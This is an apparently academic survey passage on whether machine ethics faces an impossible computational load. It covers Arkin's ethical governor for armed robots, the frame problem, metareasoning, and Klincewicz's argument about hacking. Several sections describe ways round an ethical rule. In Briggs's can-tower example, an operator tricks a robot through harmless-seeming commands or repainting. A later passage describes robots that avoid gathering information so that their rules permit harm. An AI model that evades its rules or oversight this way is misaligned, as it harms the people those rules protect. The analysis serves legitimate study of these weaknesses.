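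The governor then checks proportionality, the requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the military gain. It searches the available ways of attacking, discards any that break a prohibition, estimates the civilian harm from the rest, and compares the least harmful one with a limit that depends on the target's importance. Options that would damage the hospital broke a prohibition, and those that would damage the apartment building exceeded the limit. The governor found an option that spared both and permitted the attack, although its estimate still included a possible death in the taxi. If every option had failed, it would have suppressed the attack.

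Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, writes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional. The convoy scenario doesn't contradict this, because people had already done the difficult part, weighing civilian lives against a military advantage, before the aircraft took off. Arkin told Robohub that a human assigns the military necessity of each target, and the experimenters made up the table that converts necessity into a limit on harm. Nallur is therefore right about the judgement, although a machine can easily do the search itself.

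### The cost of each step

The published design allows a rough estimate of how the governor's work grows.

| Step | Work | What the work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty check | One comparison for each possible target | Number of targets |
| Fetching constraints | A search of the stored records | Number of stored constraints |
| Prohibitions and obligations | Looking up whether each condition is true | Total length of the active constraints |
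| Proportionality | Checking prohibitions and estimating harm for each option | Number of options, multiplied by the work of judging one |

The prototype's constraints are formulas of propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". The blackboard already contains the statements' truth values, so the interpreter only has to read through each formula. This is much easier than finding out whether any combination of truth values would make a long formula true, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. A thousand constraints with ten conditions each would require ten thousand look-ups, which would take an ordinary processor about a thousandth of a second.

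In their later account, Arkin and colleagues say the governor needs only first-order predicate logic, which adds "every" and "some". This would increase the work somewhat, because to apply a rule about "any civilian near the target", the robot would have to check each person it has detected. The work is still manageable with a finite list of people and short rules. The proportionality search probably takes the most computation of any step in the table, but designers can limit it by having the robot consider fewer options, at the risk of missing the least harmful one.

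The governor also saves computation by judging each proposed action separately, since judging whole sequences of future actions would require far more. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness of ethical governors, because actions that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable course of conduct. For example, ten attacks might each stay within the limit on civilian harm but together devastate a village. Arkin's wider architecture has a guilt mechanism that responds to accumulated harm, but the governor recomputes its evidence for every proposed action.

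For the steps in the table, which are all tractable, the design seems to avoid the objection from computational load. These steps are consistent with Powers's claim that rules are computationally tractable, and not with Lin, Bekey and Abney's word "impossible". The table omits the second step of the decision, in which the evidence module turns sensor data into assertions. Nobody can estimate from the design how much computation that step needs, because its designers had not yet chosen the methods of evidential reasoning, which they expected to be probabilistic.

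### What the governor takes as given

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan acknowledged "a major assumption of this research", that a robot could tell targets apart accurately despite the fog of war. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) quote this passage and point out that the governor's case studies supply the necessary information as part of the scenario. The other systems in their survey that reason from logical or numerical descriptions similarly use very simple ways of interpreting evidence, or an "oracle" that delivers the facts in the right form. Dennis and Fisher call combining different kinds of evidence a "particularly under-explored" part of the field.

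The cemetery simulation specified that the people below were soldiers. A real aircraft would have to infer this from images and other reports. Arkin and colleagues conceded that accurate discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to surpass humans eventually, thanks to faster processors, a wider range of sensors and networks that collect data from many vantage points. More data would help fill gaps in the robot's knowledge, but the robot would have to interpret and reconcile all of it in time, which brings back some of the computational load that the short rules had removed.

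How well a machine can classify a target depends on what the target is. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which detects objects by radar and uses features such as direction and speed to decide whether to engage them. Such features help a great deal in identifying an incoming rocket but very little in judging whether a man in a street is a combatant. The entry reports continuing controversy over whether machines can distinguish combatants from civilians as the law requires, or ever will. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the "crucial question" about Arkin's governor is how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies situations correctly, because it must classify a situation before it can apply the coded rules.

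The designers use a certainty threshold to protect against misclassification. For each possible target, the perceptual system produces a pair (p, λ), where p is the class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and λ is the certainty of that classification. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack. If λ reaches τ, the evidence module asserts that the target is discriminated, and the constraints treat this as fact. If τ is 0.90, for example, targets classified with certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 produce the same assertion, so the interpreter treats them the same. The threshold prevents attacks when λ is low, but it cannot catch a misclassification when λ reaches τ. It is harder to say whether any threshold could show that a robot has enough information to act.

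Missing information can either block an attack or allow one. The governor withholds permission if the target's class is in doubt or there is no relevant obligation. It also requires every prohibition to be false, and missing information can leave a prohibition false when it should be true. If the map omits the cemetery, no assertion about a landmark reaches the blackboard, so the ban on attacking cultural property does not block the attack. The designers could prevent this by treating every unknown condition as a reason not to fire, but the robot might then hardly ever fire, since it can seldom rule out everything the prohibitions mention. The governor is more cautious than Olson's Kantian test, which permits the most when it has the fewest facts, but it has a similar weakness when the robot fails to detect protected places or people. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz has made a related criticism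 of the governor, referring to the frame problem.

The simulations show that the parts of the governor work together and that, given true assertions, it reached the verdicts its designers wanted. They cannot show how often a robot in the field would attack the wrong people, because the scenarios supplied correct classifications. They also provide little evidence of how the rules would fare in situations nobody had prepared for. The governor spared the funeral because of the cemetery, and no assertion covered mourning. If the same soldiers had carried the coffin along an open road inside the zone, the rule on cultural property would not have applied, and the verdict would have depended on the other rules and on whether the harm estimate included any civilians among the mourners. Nallur raises the general problem that designers must choose the rules beforehand, so a robot may be unable to cope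 with a situation they did not anticipate.

### Later versions

Arkin told Robohub that the military system was a proof of concept, "not intended to be fielded", and that the project ended around 2010. He did not know whether the US Department of Defense would use it. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback".

Arkin's group next used the governor in health care. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin designed a version for people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers misread them. The robot watches patient and caregiver together and intervenes when either breaks a rule, for example by shouting. The rules come from occupational therapy guides. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*,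 the team installed the system on a humanoid robot, filmed staged interventions, and interviewed people aged 60 or older about whether the robot had responded appropriately. The study tested the choice of rules and responses more than the robot's ability to understand a real quarrel. A raised voice is easy to detect, but Arkin told Robohub that the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was under threat.

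Other researchers have worked on proving that such a system chooses correctly. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies formal verification to a robot that can stop a person from falling into a hole. One property is that if the robot's chosen action makes it fall in, every alternative would also have led to the person or the robot falling in, or to the person colliding with something. The proof covers the choice between predicted outcomes, but the robot still depends on those predictions being right.

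A recent governor for robot arms replaces the assumption of accurate classification with a trained model, whose errors its designers could count. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The model reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The governor turns this estimate into a risk score:

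R = 0.6 × (probability that the task is unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance of the probabilities)

If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task. The last two terms partly cancel each other because uncertainty is greatest when the model gives "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability, while the variance of the two probabilities is greatest when one of them is 1.

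In validation, the model classified about 73 per cent of cases correctly (1,173 acceptable and 866 unacceptable). It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable cases and missed 419 of the unacceptable ones, about a third. During training, its error measure kept falling on the training examples but roughly tripled on the validation examples, from 0.55 to nearly 1.75. This pattern often means that a model has come to assign higher certainty to its wrong answers, which would be a serious flaw in a system that relies on a certainty threshold. The task was also easier than a battlefield robot's in one respect, because the model received written descriptions and did not have to interpret a scene through sensors.

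Work on weapons still tends to assume the classifier's accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to test the ethical decisions of autonomous weapons in simulation. In its invented example, sensors identify hostile armoured vehicles with 85 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall. The example assumes that a minimum overall accuracy of 88 per cent is known from the model's development. At 85 per cent precision, 15 of every 100 objects the sensors label as hostile vehicles are something else. If those labels passed the certainty threshold, a governor would check its constraints against all 100 as though each were a hostile vehicle.

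## Predicting the effects of an action: the frame problem

A robot can classify everything around it correctly and still do harm because it fails to predict the effects of its next action. Wallach wanted a moral machine to know the effects of its actions, and he attributed the difficulty of this to the frame problem. Writers use that name for two problems. The narrow one is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged, and logicians have largely solved it. The wide one is how a reasoner finds the facts relevant to a decision without going through all the others. The computational load objection depends on the wide problem, so solving the narrow one does not answer it.

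### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early researchers in artificial intelligence, described the narrow problem in 1969. They wanted machines to deduce the results of actions from formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the trouble with two of them, which amount to this:

- Once the robot has painted an object a certain colour, the object has that colour.
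- Once the robot has moved an object to a certain place, the object is in that place.

Suppose a red object is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. If the robot's formulas describe only what each action changes, they prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The designer has to add frame axioms, which specify that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

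Two actions and two properties need only two frame axioms, but because most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties need almost M × N. A robot with 50 actions and 200 properties to track has 10,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes five properties, 250 pairs are effects and the other 9,750 each need a frame axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put the total about twice as high, since each property an action doesn't affect needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

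People avoid all this by assuming that an action changes nothing unless there is reason to think it does. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule directly because its set of exceptions is open-ended, and early attempts to write it in logics that allow exceptions had problems. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A simple version of the rule permits the expected result, that the victim dies, but equally permits the gun to become unloaded during the wait and the victim to live.

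Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a solution within ordinary logic. He used one formula for each property, a "successor state axiom", where earlier designers had needed one for nearly every pair of action and property. For a property F and an action a, it has this form:

F holds after a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

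Brachman and Levesque give the axiom for being broken. An object is broken after an action if and only if one of these is true:

- the action was dropping the object, and the object is fragile;
- the action was exploding a bomb next to the object;
- the object was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

It follows that talking on the phone breaks nothing, although no formula mentions phones. The robot with 50 actions now needs 200 successor state axioms instead of 9,750 frame axioms. It also needs some short axioms about when each action is possible and which actions are distinct.

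Reiter calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. It requires that actions have definite effects, and the axioms stay short only if few actions affect each property. Weapons make the second condition harder to meet, because exploding a bomb changes most things nearby. The designer must also have listed every way in which an action can change a property. If nobody has written down that shelling a road can burst the water main beneath it, the robot will prove that the main is intact instead of treating its state as unknown.

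A short list of axioms does not guarantee short computations. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the effort of writing down what stays the same from the effort of computing it. In his example, a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea and she drinks it. To prove that the tea killed her, a machine must first prove that she was still alive after he poured the milk. With Reiter's axioms, it has to carry each fact it needs through every intermediate step separately. Thielscher's alternative updates the whole state at once, even when the machine knows only part of the starting state. But even the separate updates are very little work for a computer, since carrying 200 known facts through ten actions takes 2,000 steps. The narrow problem therefore does not support Lin and colleagues' claim that the load is impossible.

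### Dennett's three robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the wide problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. R1 has the bomb's location in its memory but does not infer that the bomb will come out with the battery.

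The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. Their last model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes again.

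R1D1 fails because of excessive inference, so better information would not have saved it. Dennett imagines giving the robot the exact probability of every effect of its actions. This information includes the 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon, along with countless other probabilities, such as that of the door opening inwards. The robot still has to find the one that matters before the bomb goes off.

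Adding statements about relevance does not help a machine that works by deduction. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who explains that new axioms never cancel old conclusions in ordinary logic. The system would therefore still draw all the useless conclusions, and would also conclude that they were useless. R2D1 does roughly the same.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In his view, any of a reasoner's beliefs might bear on what it is doing, so nobody can decide in advance which ones are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The usual programming shortcut is to update only the facts the action directly concerns, here the position of the cup. This goes wrong if there was a spoon in the cup, because the spoon has moved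 too. Which effects matter also depends on the task, since the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or wipe the empty shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, and Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, argued that this leads to a regress of ever broader contexts.

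Fast search does not solve the problem either. A search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone must first think of searching for the two together.

Some philosophers doubt that the narrow and wide problems have much to do with each other. Eric Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, called the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem, and Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing their term. The dispute over the name matters little for robot ethics, because a robot that must act in seconds still needs some way to find what is relevant.

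A moral rule does give a machine some help that R1D1 lacked, because it names the outcome that matters and the machine can work backwards from there. Logicians call this method goal regression, and Reiter's paper also deals with it. To find out whether a plan would leave the battery broken, the machine takes the axiom for "broken" and checks whether a bomb would explode next to the battery. This check uses the axiom for position, which should state that things on a wagon move with it. The machine never has to consider the colour of the walls. R1D1 ran out of time because it reasoned forwards, from the action to anything that followed from it.

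Working backwards from a forbidden outcome is efficient when that outcome has few causes. Harm to civilians has a great many, including shrapnel, smoke, a blocked road to the hospital and a power cut in its wards, and each of these has its own causes. A machine can search the causes its designers listed, but listing them is difficult, and the search will miss any cause that nobody thought of.

### A rule about can towers

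In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs of Tufts University brought the wide problem into machine ethics with a thought experiment about the robot among the soda-can towers. He made the ethics trivial so that any wrongdoing would have to come from somewhere else. The robot, M1, has only one rule, which is to leave other people's towers standing. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator owns all the others.

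M1 refuses the order to knock down the red tower. It also accepts simple movement commands, which are go straight, turn left, turn right and go backwards. The operator uses these to position M1 in front of the red tower, then tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the tower. Its moral reasoning contains no error, but it lacks the information that driving forward knocks over whatever is in the way, so it doesn't classify the command as knocking down a tower.

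A programmer can easily add a rule that going straight will destroy a tower directly ahead. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or M1 might hit a neighbouring tower that topples into it. M1 needs more inference rules for these cases and must also perceive where the towers stand. Briggs then considers letting M1 move towers around, throw objects and repaint towers, which he says would make the programmer's task "a nightmare". For example, M1 tells who owns a tower by its colour, so an operator could have it paint the red tower green and then order it to knock down a green tower.

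Even a robot with all the right inference rules would have to apply them in time. Briggs predicts a combinatorial explosion in the ways an operator could trick it, and simple arithmetic supports his prediction. Four movement commands allow just over a million different sequences of ten commands, and seven allow about 282 million. He worries that an armed robot under enemy attack would be working through millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

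M1 can avoid examining all these sequences by checking, before each movement, whether that movement would bring down the red tower. This takes one check per command and handles all the driving cases, provided M1 can predict which objects will knock over which others. The check fails when the harm depends on several steps that are harmless individually, as with the repainting. A designer can fix that case by linking ownership to the tower itself, but only after anticipating the trick. In the room with the cans, missing inference rules are therefore a more convincing problem than lack of computing time. Briggs did not build the robot or measure its decision times.

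Briggs also considers whether parts of Arkin's design could reduce the computational load. Arkin proposed a "responsibility adviser" that lets a human override the ethical governor after entering credentials, which leaves a record of who did it. Arkin meant this for cases in which the governor wrongly forbids or permits something, but Briggs points out that it would also help when a robot gets stuck reasoning. It is a poor remedy for M1, however, because the operator is the person trying to get around the rule. The record might deter an operator who fears punishment, but it would not itself keep the tower from falling.

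The robot could also vary how much computation it spends looking for manipulation. Briggs suggests basing this on a measure of the robot's trust in its operator. Arkin's guilt mechanism already does something similar for the robot's own mistakes, making it more cautious after a violation without working out what went wrong. Both methods take little computation because they avoid the question of which facts matter. A trust score can set how long the robot looks for manipulation, but it doesn't help the robot decide where to look, and the robot has to judge the operator's intentions to calculate the score.

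### Klincewicz's argument against the ethical governor

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, turned the wide problem against Arkin's ethical governor. His argument has five steps:

1. To act ethically, an armed robot must work out which possible consequences of an attack are relevant. The governor assumes that this has already happened.
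2. A robot that cannot do this is either paralysed, like R1D1, or rash, like R1.
3. Software that could do it would be enormously complex.
4. Complex software contains many bugs, and hackers can exploit them.
5. The harm from hacked weapons would outweigh the good that ethical weapons might do, so armies should not deploy them.

Klincewicz cites Arkin's description of the simulated attack on a convoy near a hospital as evidence that the governor takes relevance for granted. In that description, the aircraft has "discriminated" the convoy, the governor will "assess" whether force is permissible, and the interpreter "determines" that an obligation applies. Klincewicz argues that each of these verbs hides an unsolved problem. He distinguishes the frame problem from what he calls the representation problem, which is how the symbols in a robot's software come to stand for the right things in the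 world. Telling a convoy from other traffic belongs to the representation problem, so only assessing and determining concern relevance. Those two steps were easy in the simulation because people had already chosen the active rules and the kinds of harm to count.

Klincewicz is therefore right about what the governor assumes. Whether the assumption is dangerous depends on how far the mission departs from what those people had in mind. Suppose one vehicle in the convoy is a tanker full of chlorine, and the wind is blowing towards the apartment building. If the harm estimate covers only blast and fragments, the governor will find an attack that spares the building and permit it, and the gas will kill the residents. R1 made the same mistake. The robot may have classified the tanker correctly and measured the wind, but nothing in its software connects the two.

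Klincewicz rejects the optimistic reply that simple if-then rules are enough and the robot only needs better computer vision. He notes that Arkin himself did not expect machines to assess military necessity in the field or to identify targets accurately in the near term. Klincewicz regards both tasks as searches through a huge, poorly defined space of possibilities. These examples don't quite answer the optimist, because in Arkin's prototype a human supplies the assessment of military necessity, and better vision would help with identifying targets. The chlorine tanker is a stronger counterexample because the robot can see everything it needs to see.

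A robot can avoid both paralysis and rashness by thinking for a fixed time and holding fire if it has not reached a verdict. R1D1's delay was fatal because a bomb was ticking, but a weapon that holds fire usually does less harm than one that fires in error, although it may fail to protect troops under attack. Klincewicz says that human soldiers "at least know when to stop thinking", but they often stop too early. Dennett stresses that intelligent people regularly overlook flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards. He says they get by with remembered stories of other people's blunders and frequent checks as they go along. A robot could also proceed in small steps and check the results, but it could not do this with a missile it had already fired.

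Fodor's answer to the time limit is that it doesn't determine which considerations the robot should examine before time runs out. A robot that spent its two seconds on the colour of the walls would hold fire every time and be useless. The designer needs a good order of search, and for a familiar kind of mission people can supply one, with protected buildings and nearby civilians at the top. The wide problem remains just as hard when the decisive fact is one that nobody would have put near the top.

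In a footnote, Klincewicz grants that philosophers disagree about how to state the frame problem and even about whether it exists. He asks sceptics to take his example as showing that the governor has far less common-sense knowledge than living creatures do. This makes the argument easier to accept, but it then shows only that the governor lacks knowledge that someone could supply, not that a robot with that knowledge would freeze.

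### Associative networks and the global workspace

Klincewicz does not think the wide problem is unsolvable. He suggests that it may arise only for machines that store sentence-like symbols and apply rules of inference to them. One alternative is an associative network, in which activity passes between connected nodes according to statistical associations. Such a network processes the situation as a whole instead of checking implications one by one. It produces an answer in a roughly predictable time, so it should not freeze as R1D1 did. It can still act rashly, because its associations may not give weight to the fact that matters in an unusual case. Some philosophers therefore argue that the frame problem arises for networks too. In 2015 Klincewicz called sophisticated programs of this kind "merely a promissory note". Language models built since then have made that judgement out of date,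 though their existence does not show that they make good moral judgements in war.

He saw more promise in hybrid systems, particularly the global workspace, a theory psychologists developed to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work at the same time, each on its own kind of information. Those that find something relevant to the current goal send it to a shared workspace, where a slower system reasons about it step by step. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that the brain copes with the frame problem in this way.

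In a military robot, one process might look for protected buildings, another for people, and another for dangerous chemicals. The processes run in parallel, so the robot waits only as long as the slowest one takes. If the chemical process detected the tanker and the weather process reported the wind, both facts could reach the workspace together, and a governor could then apply its rules to them. The design handles R1D1's problem well, because no central reasoner has to consider and dismiss each irrelevant fact. But someone must have built or trained the chemical process, and the robot needs a way to choose among alarms when many go off at once, as they would in a battle.

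From these possibilities, Klincewicz concludes that any solution will be enormously complex. He expects it to need many search algorithms, each for a different kind of situation, such as a hostage crisis or fighting in a dense forest. He offers no proof, only the remark that "there is no mathematical formula for intelligence". A trained network doesn't fit this description well, because its program can be fairly short and most of its complexity lies in numbers set during training. This matters for the next step of his argument, which cites evidence linking bugs to a program's size, the sophistication of its algorithms and the number of its features. Networks have other weaknesses, including vulnerability to inputs that an enemy has designed to mislead them, but these are not programming errors of the kind he describes.

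### Hacking as the price of a solution

The link between bugs and hacking is the best supported part of the argument. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program receives more data than it has set aside memory for, and the computer can end up running commands that an attacker has hidden in the excess. Klincewicz adds that militants in Iraq recorded the camera feeds of American Predator drones, and that hacking may explain how a stealth drone was lost. However, being able to watch a drone's video does not mean being able to control its weapons. These aircraft also had no software for working out moral relevance, so the cases show that military systems are vulnerable in general, but not how much a solution to the frame problem would add to the risk.

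Klincewicz argues that two requirements in the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons conflict. Designs must be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks, and they must be protected against tampering. The first requirement calls for complex software, he argues, which makes the second hard or impossible to meet. A designer could reduce the conflict by keeping the governor, which releases the weapon, small and separate from the complex software that interprets the scene. Engineers could then examine the governor line by line, though hackers could still manipulate it by corrupting the information it receives.

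Klincewicz considers several ways to reduce the danger. Firewalls and better security procedures would help, but he thinks determined professional hackers would defeat them. Armies could wait to deploy the robots until security was ahead of the weapons, though each would be tempted to deploy before its rivals did. The most drastic measure is to cut the robot off from all communication, which he admits would make it difficult or impossible to hijack. It would then resemble an artillery shell that picks its own target, and nobody could call it back. It would also lose the human override that Briggs hoped would free a robot stuck in its computations. Klincewicz adds that it would be hard to say who was responsible if such a weapon killed innocent people, and that it would suit only stable, predictable places such as a desert or the open sea.

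This last concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Isolation is practical in an empty desert or on the open sea, but the frame problem is also mildest there. Few facts can be relevant to an attack in such places, so a robot has much less need of the complex software that was supposed to make it vulnerable. His argument is strongest in cities, where isolation is difficult and the frame problem remains.

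His conclusion that armies should never deploy such weapons also depends on the assumption that hacked robots would do significantly more harm than soldiers who break the laws of war. He says in a footnote that this assumption needs a more rigorous, quantitative defence, which he does not provide. In any case, the argument from hacking applies only if someone has solved the frame problem, at least approximately. It concerns the harm that could follow from a solution, and gives no reason to think that the computational load is impossible to handle.

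### Whether rules can capture moral relevance

The problem so far has been finding the facts that bear on a given rule. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons also question whether rules can settle which facts are morally relevant in the first place. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), they start from cognitive science, where attempts to explain thinking as the application of programmable rules keep running into the wide frame problem. They argue that this favours the claims that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures what people ought to do, and that people can master morality without such a set.

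Particularists deny that morality consists of general principles. They hold that a feature can count against an action in one case and not in another. For example, the fact that a building is a mosque is normally a strong reason not to shell it, but that reason may weaken or disappear when troops are firing from its windows. If exceptions like this have no end, a robot that predicted every effect of its actions perfectly would still lack a complete rule for deciding which effects counted. Faster computers and better sensors would not help, because no such rule would exist.

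However, we may not be able to infer what morality is like from how human minds work. People catch balls without solving the equations that describe the balls' flight. Similarly, morality might have exact principles even if human brains do not work by applying them. The case for particularism therefore needs support from ethical examples in which every proposed principle fails.

Even if Horgan and Timmons are right, their argument does only limited damage to machine ethics. They deny that exceptionless principles capture all of morality, but machines could still use rules that hold in most cases, with human help. If people acquire moral competence without a complete set of principles, as their second claim holds, a machine might do so too, which is somewhat encouraging for builders of learning machines. Such a machine would not be fully rule-based, and it would be harder to inspect than the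 rule-based machines that attracted designers for that reason.

The laws of war fall between these positions. States wrote them as general rules so that soldiers with little time could follow them, and a robot can apply many of them without a theory of all morality. But there is no list of the facts that make civilian harm "excessive" under the rule on proportionality. Arkin's group replaced that judgement with a table of numbers in the governor. Horgan and Timmons's argument suggests that no table could replace it in every case.

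## Judging whether the available information is enough

Even a robot that can identify the relevant facts may have too few of them to justify firing. Wallach and the Navy report therefore list a separate demand, that the machine estimate whether its initial information is sufficient. Suppose two robots each have a map that shows no hospital near the target. Surveyors checked one map last week, while the other dates from before the war. The robots store identical facts about the neighbourhood, but only the robot with the recent map has good reason to rely on them. A robot therefore needs information about how complete its records are, which facts about streets and buildings do not provide.

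A robot has enough information, roughly, if nothing it could still find out in time would be likely to change the right decision. Whether it has enough depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. A blurred image of a man with a long object may be enough to justify ordering him to stop but far too little to justify shooting him.

### Missing records and unlisted exceptions

Many databases rely on the assumption that whatever they don't record is false, which Raymond Reiter named the closed-world assumption in 1978. If an airline's timetable lists no flight from Oslo to Lima, travellers conclude that there is none. The assumption saves the airline from listing every pair of cities it doesn't connect, and it is safe because the airline knows all its own flights. Nobody has such a complete record of who is sheltering in a town's cellars. Arkin's ethical governor nevertheless works in a similar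 way. If a landmark is missing from its map, the ban on attacking that landmark stays inactive.

The robot could instead treat whatever it has no record of as unknown. This is safer but can take more computation, because every unknown yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations the robot might be in, and twenty such facts give more than a million. A robot can avoid this work by acting only when it can prove that the action is permissible, as Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, but then it may seldom act. Designers can also limit the closed-world assumption to records that someone can vouch for, such as the robot's stock of ammunition or the occupants of a room it has just searched. But the record of the room may be out of date as soon as the robot stops watching the door.

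Similarly, rules have more exceptions than anyone can list, a weakness John McCarthy called the qualification problem. Turning the key starts a car, unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe. Lin and colleagues describe a military version, in which officers know they cannot count on proper behaviour if the rules of engagement are incomplete, yet nobody can anticipate every situation soldiers will encounter. Armies leave the cases the rules don't cover to the soldier's judgement.

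People cope with open-ended exceptions by reasoning defeasibly: they draw a conclusion that is sound on the facts so far and withdraw it if a new fact overturns it. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui 2013), an essay dating from about 1990, gives the example of Loui choosing between renting an Alfa and renting a cheap car. His department has a 40 per cent chance of paying for the Alfa. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, and the cheap car is worth 2, so he should rent the Alfa. When he also considers how the head of his department would react, the two values fall to 8 and −4 and the expected value falls to 0.8, so he should rent the cheap car.

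The first calculation contains no mistake, and nothing in it shows that a relevant factor is missing. A robot's proof that it may attack can be just as sound and still be overturned by one more fact. The laws of war allow for this by requiring attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. To comply, the robot has to keep gathering information after it concludes that it may attack, and find the decisive fact while it can still call off the attack.

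### Asimov's knowledge clause

A designer might try to avoid the problem by writing rules that cover only what the robot knows, as Isaac Asimov did in his fiction. His First Law originally forbade a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Lin and colleagues call this original law incomplete because of cases like the contaminated water, in which the robot doesn't know that it is doing harm. Asimov's amended law forbids a robot only to do what "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, or to "knowingly" allow harm through inaction. A robot that unknowingly serves the contaminated water obeys the amended law, but the person who drinks it still falls ill.

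The amendment also creates an incentive to avoid gathering information. If two robots are ordered to shell a house and only one has a thermal camera, which shows a family inside, the amended law forbids that robot to fire but permits the other to do so. An army that wanted fewer refusals could leave the cameras off its robots, and a robot that searched for permissible plans could learn to avoid looking. The criminal who divides a bombing among several robots exploits the same weakness by making sure that none of them knows enough to refuse.

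People are usually held responsible for what they should have found out. A designer could give the robot a similar duty to investigate before it acts. The duty needs a limit, because there is almost always something more to check. It also needs a standard for how much risk matters, since a robot rarely knows for certain whether an action will cause harm. Lin and colleagues ask how a robot would decide whether the slight cancer risk from an X-ray machine justifies keeping staff away from it.

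### Deciding whether to look again

To decide whether to investigate further, the robot must estimate what another look would reveal and what would be lost by waiting. Making that estimate also takes information and time, so the robot would first have to decide whether the estimate was worth making, and so on without end. The computational load objection applies most literally here, because the robot could use up all its available time deciding whether to investigate.

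Researchers study this problem under the name of metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about and when to stop. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a measure from Russell and Wefald's work of 1991, the value of computation. For a possible computation c, it is:

value of c = (expected value of the best action after c) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of c)

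If no available computation has a positive value, the machine should stop computing and act. The same formula works for gathering information, with a further observation in place of the computation.

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate the choice with a robot that looks for metals. It can dig at one of three sites and has a test for each.

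| Site | Metal | Chance that it is there | Value if found | Time the test takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

Digging in vain is worth 0, and not digging at all is worth 1. The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, because a positive result would raise the expected value of site A to about 3.3 and change its choice. Testing for copper would be pointless, since copper is worth less than the silver it has already found. If it finds no silver, it should use the remaining time to test for copper rather than gold.

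The example shows that a test is worth running only if some result would change what the robot does. If an armed robot has already decided to hold fire on a man and no likely observation would reverse that decision, it has no reason to resolve its uncertainty about him. Skipping such tests can greatly reduce how much the robot has to observe.

Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that planning the tests is hard in general. Choosing which action to test first is NP-hard even if each action has at most one simple test, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. In a related problem, the machine has a limited number of tests to find out what state the world is in, much as the Navy report's submarine must find out what kind of ship it has detected. This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Lin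 and colleagues called the load impossible without offering a formal result, and these proofs give part of their claim some formal support.

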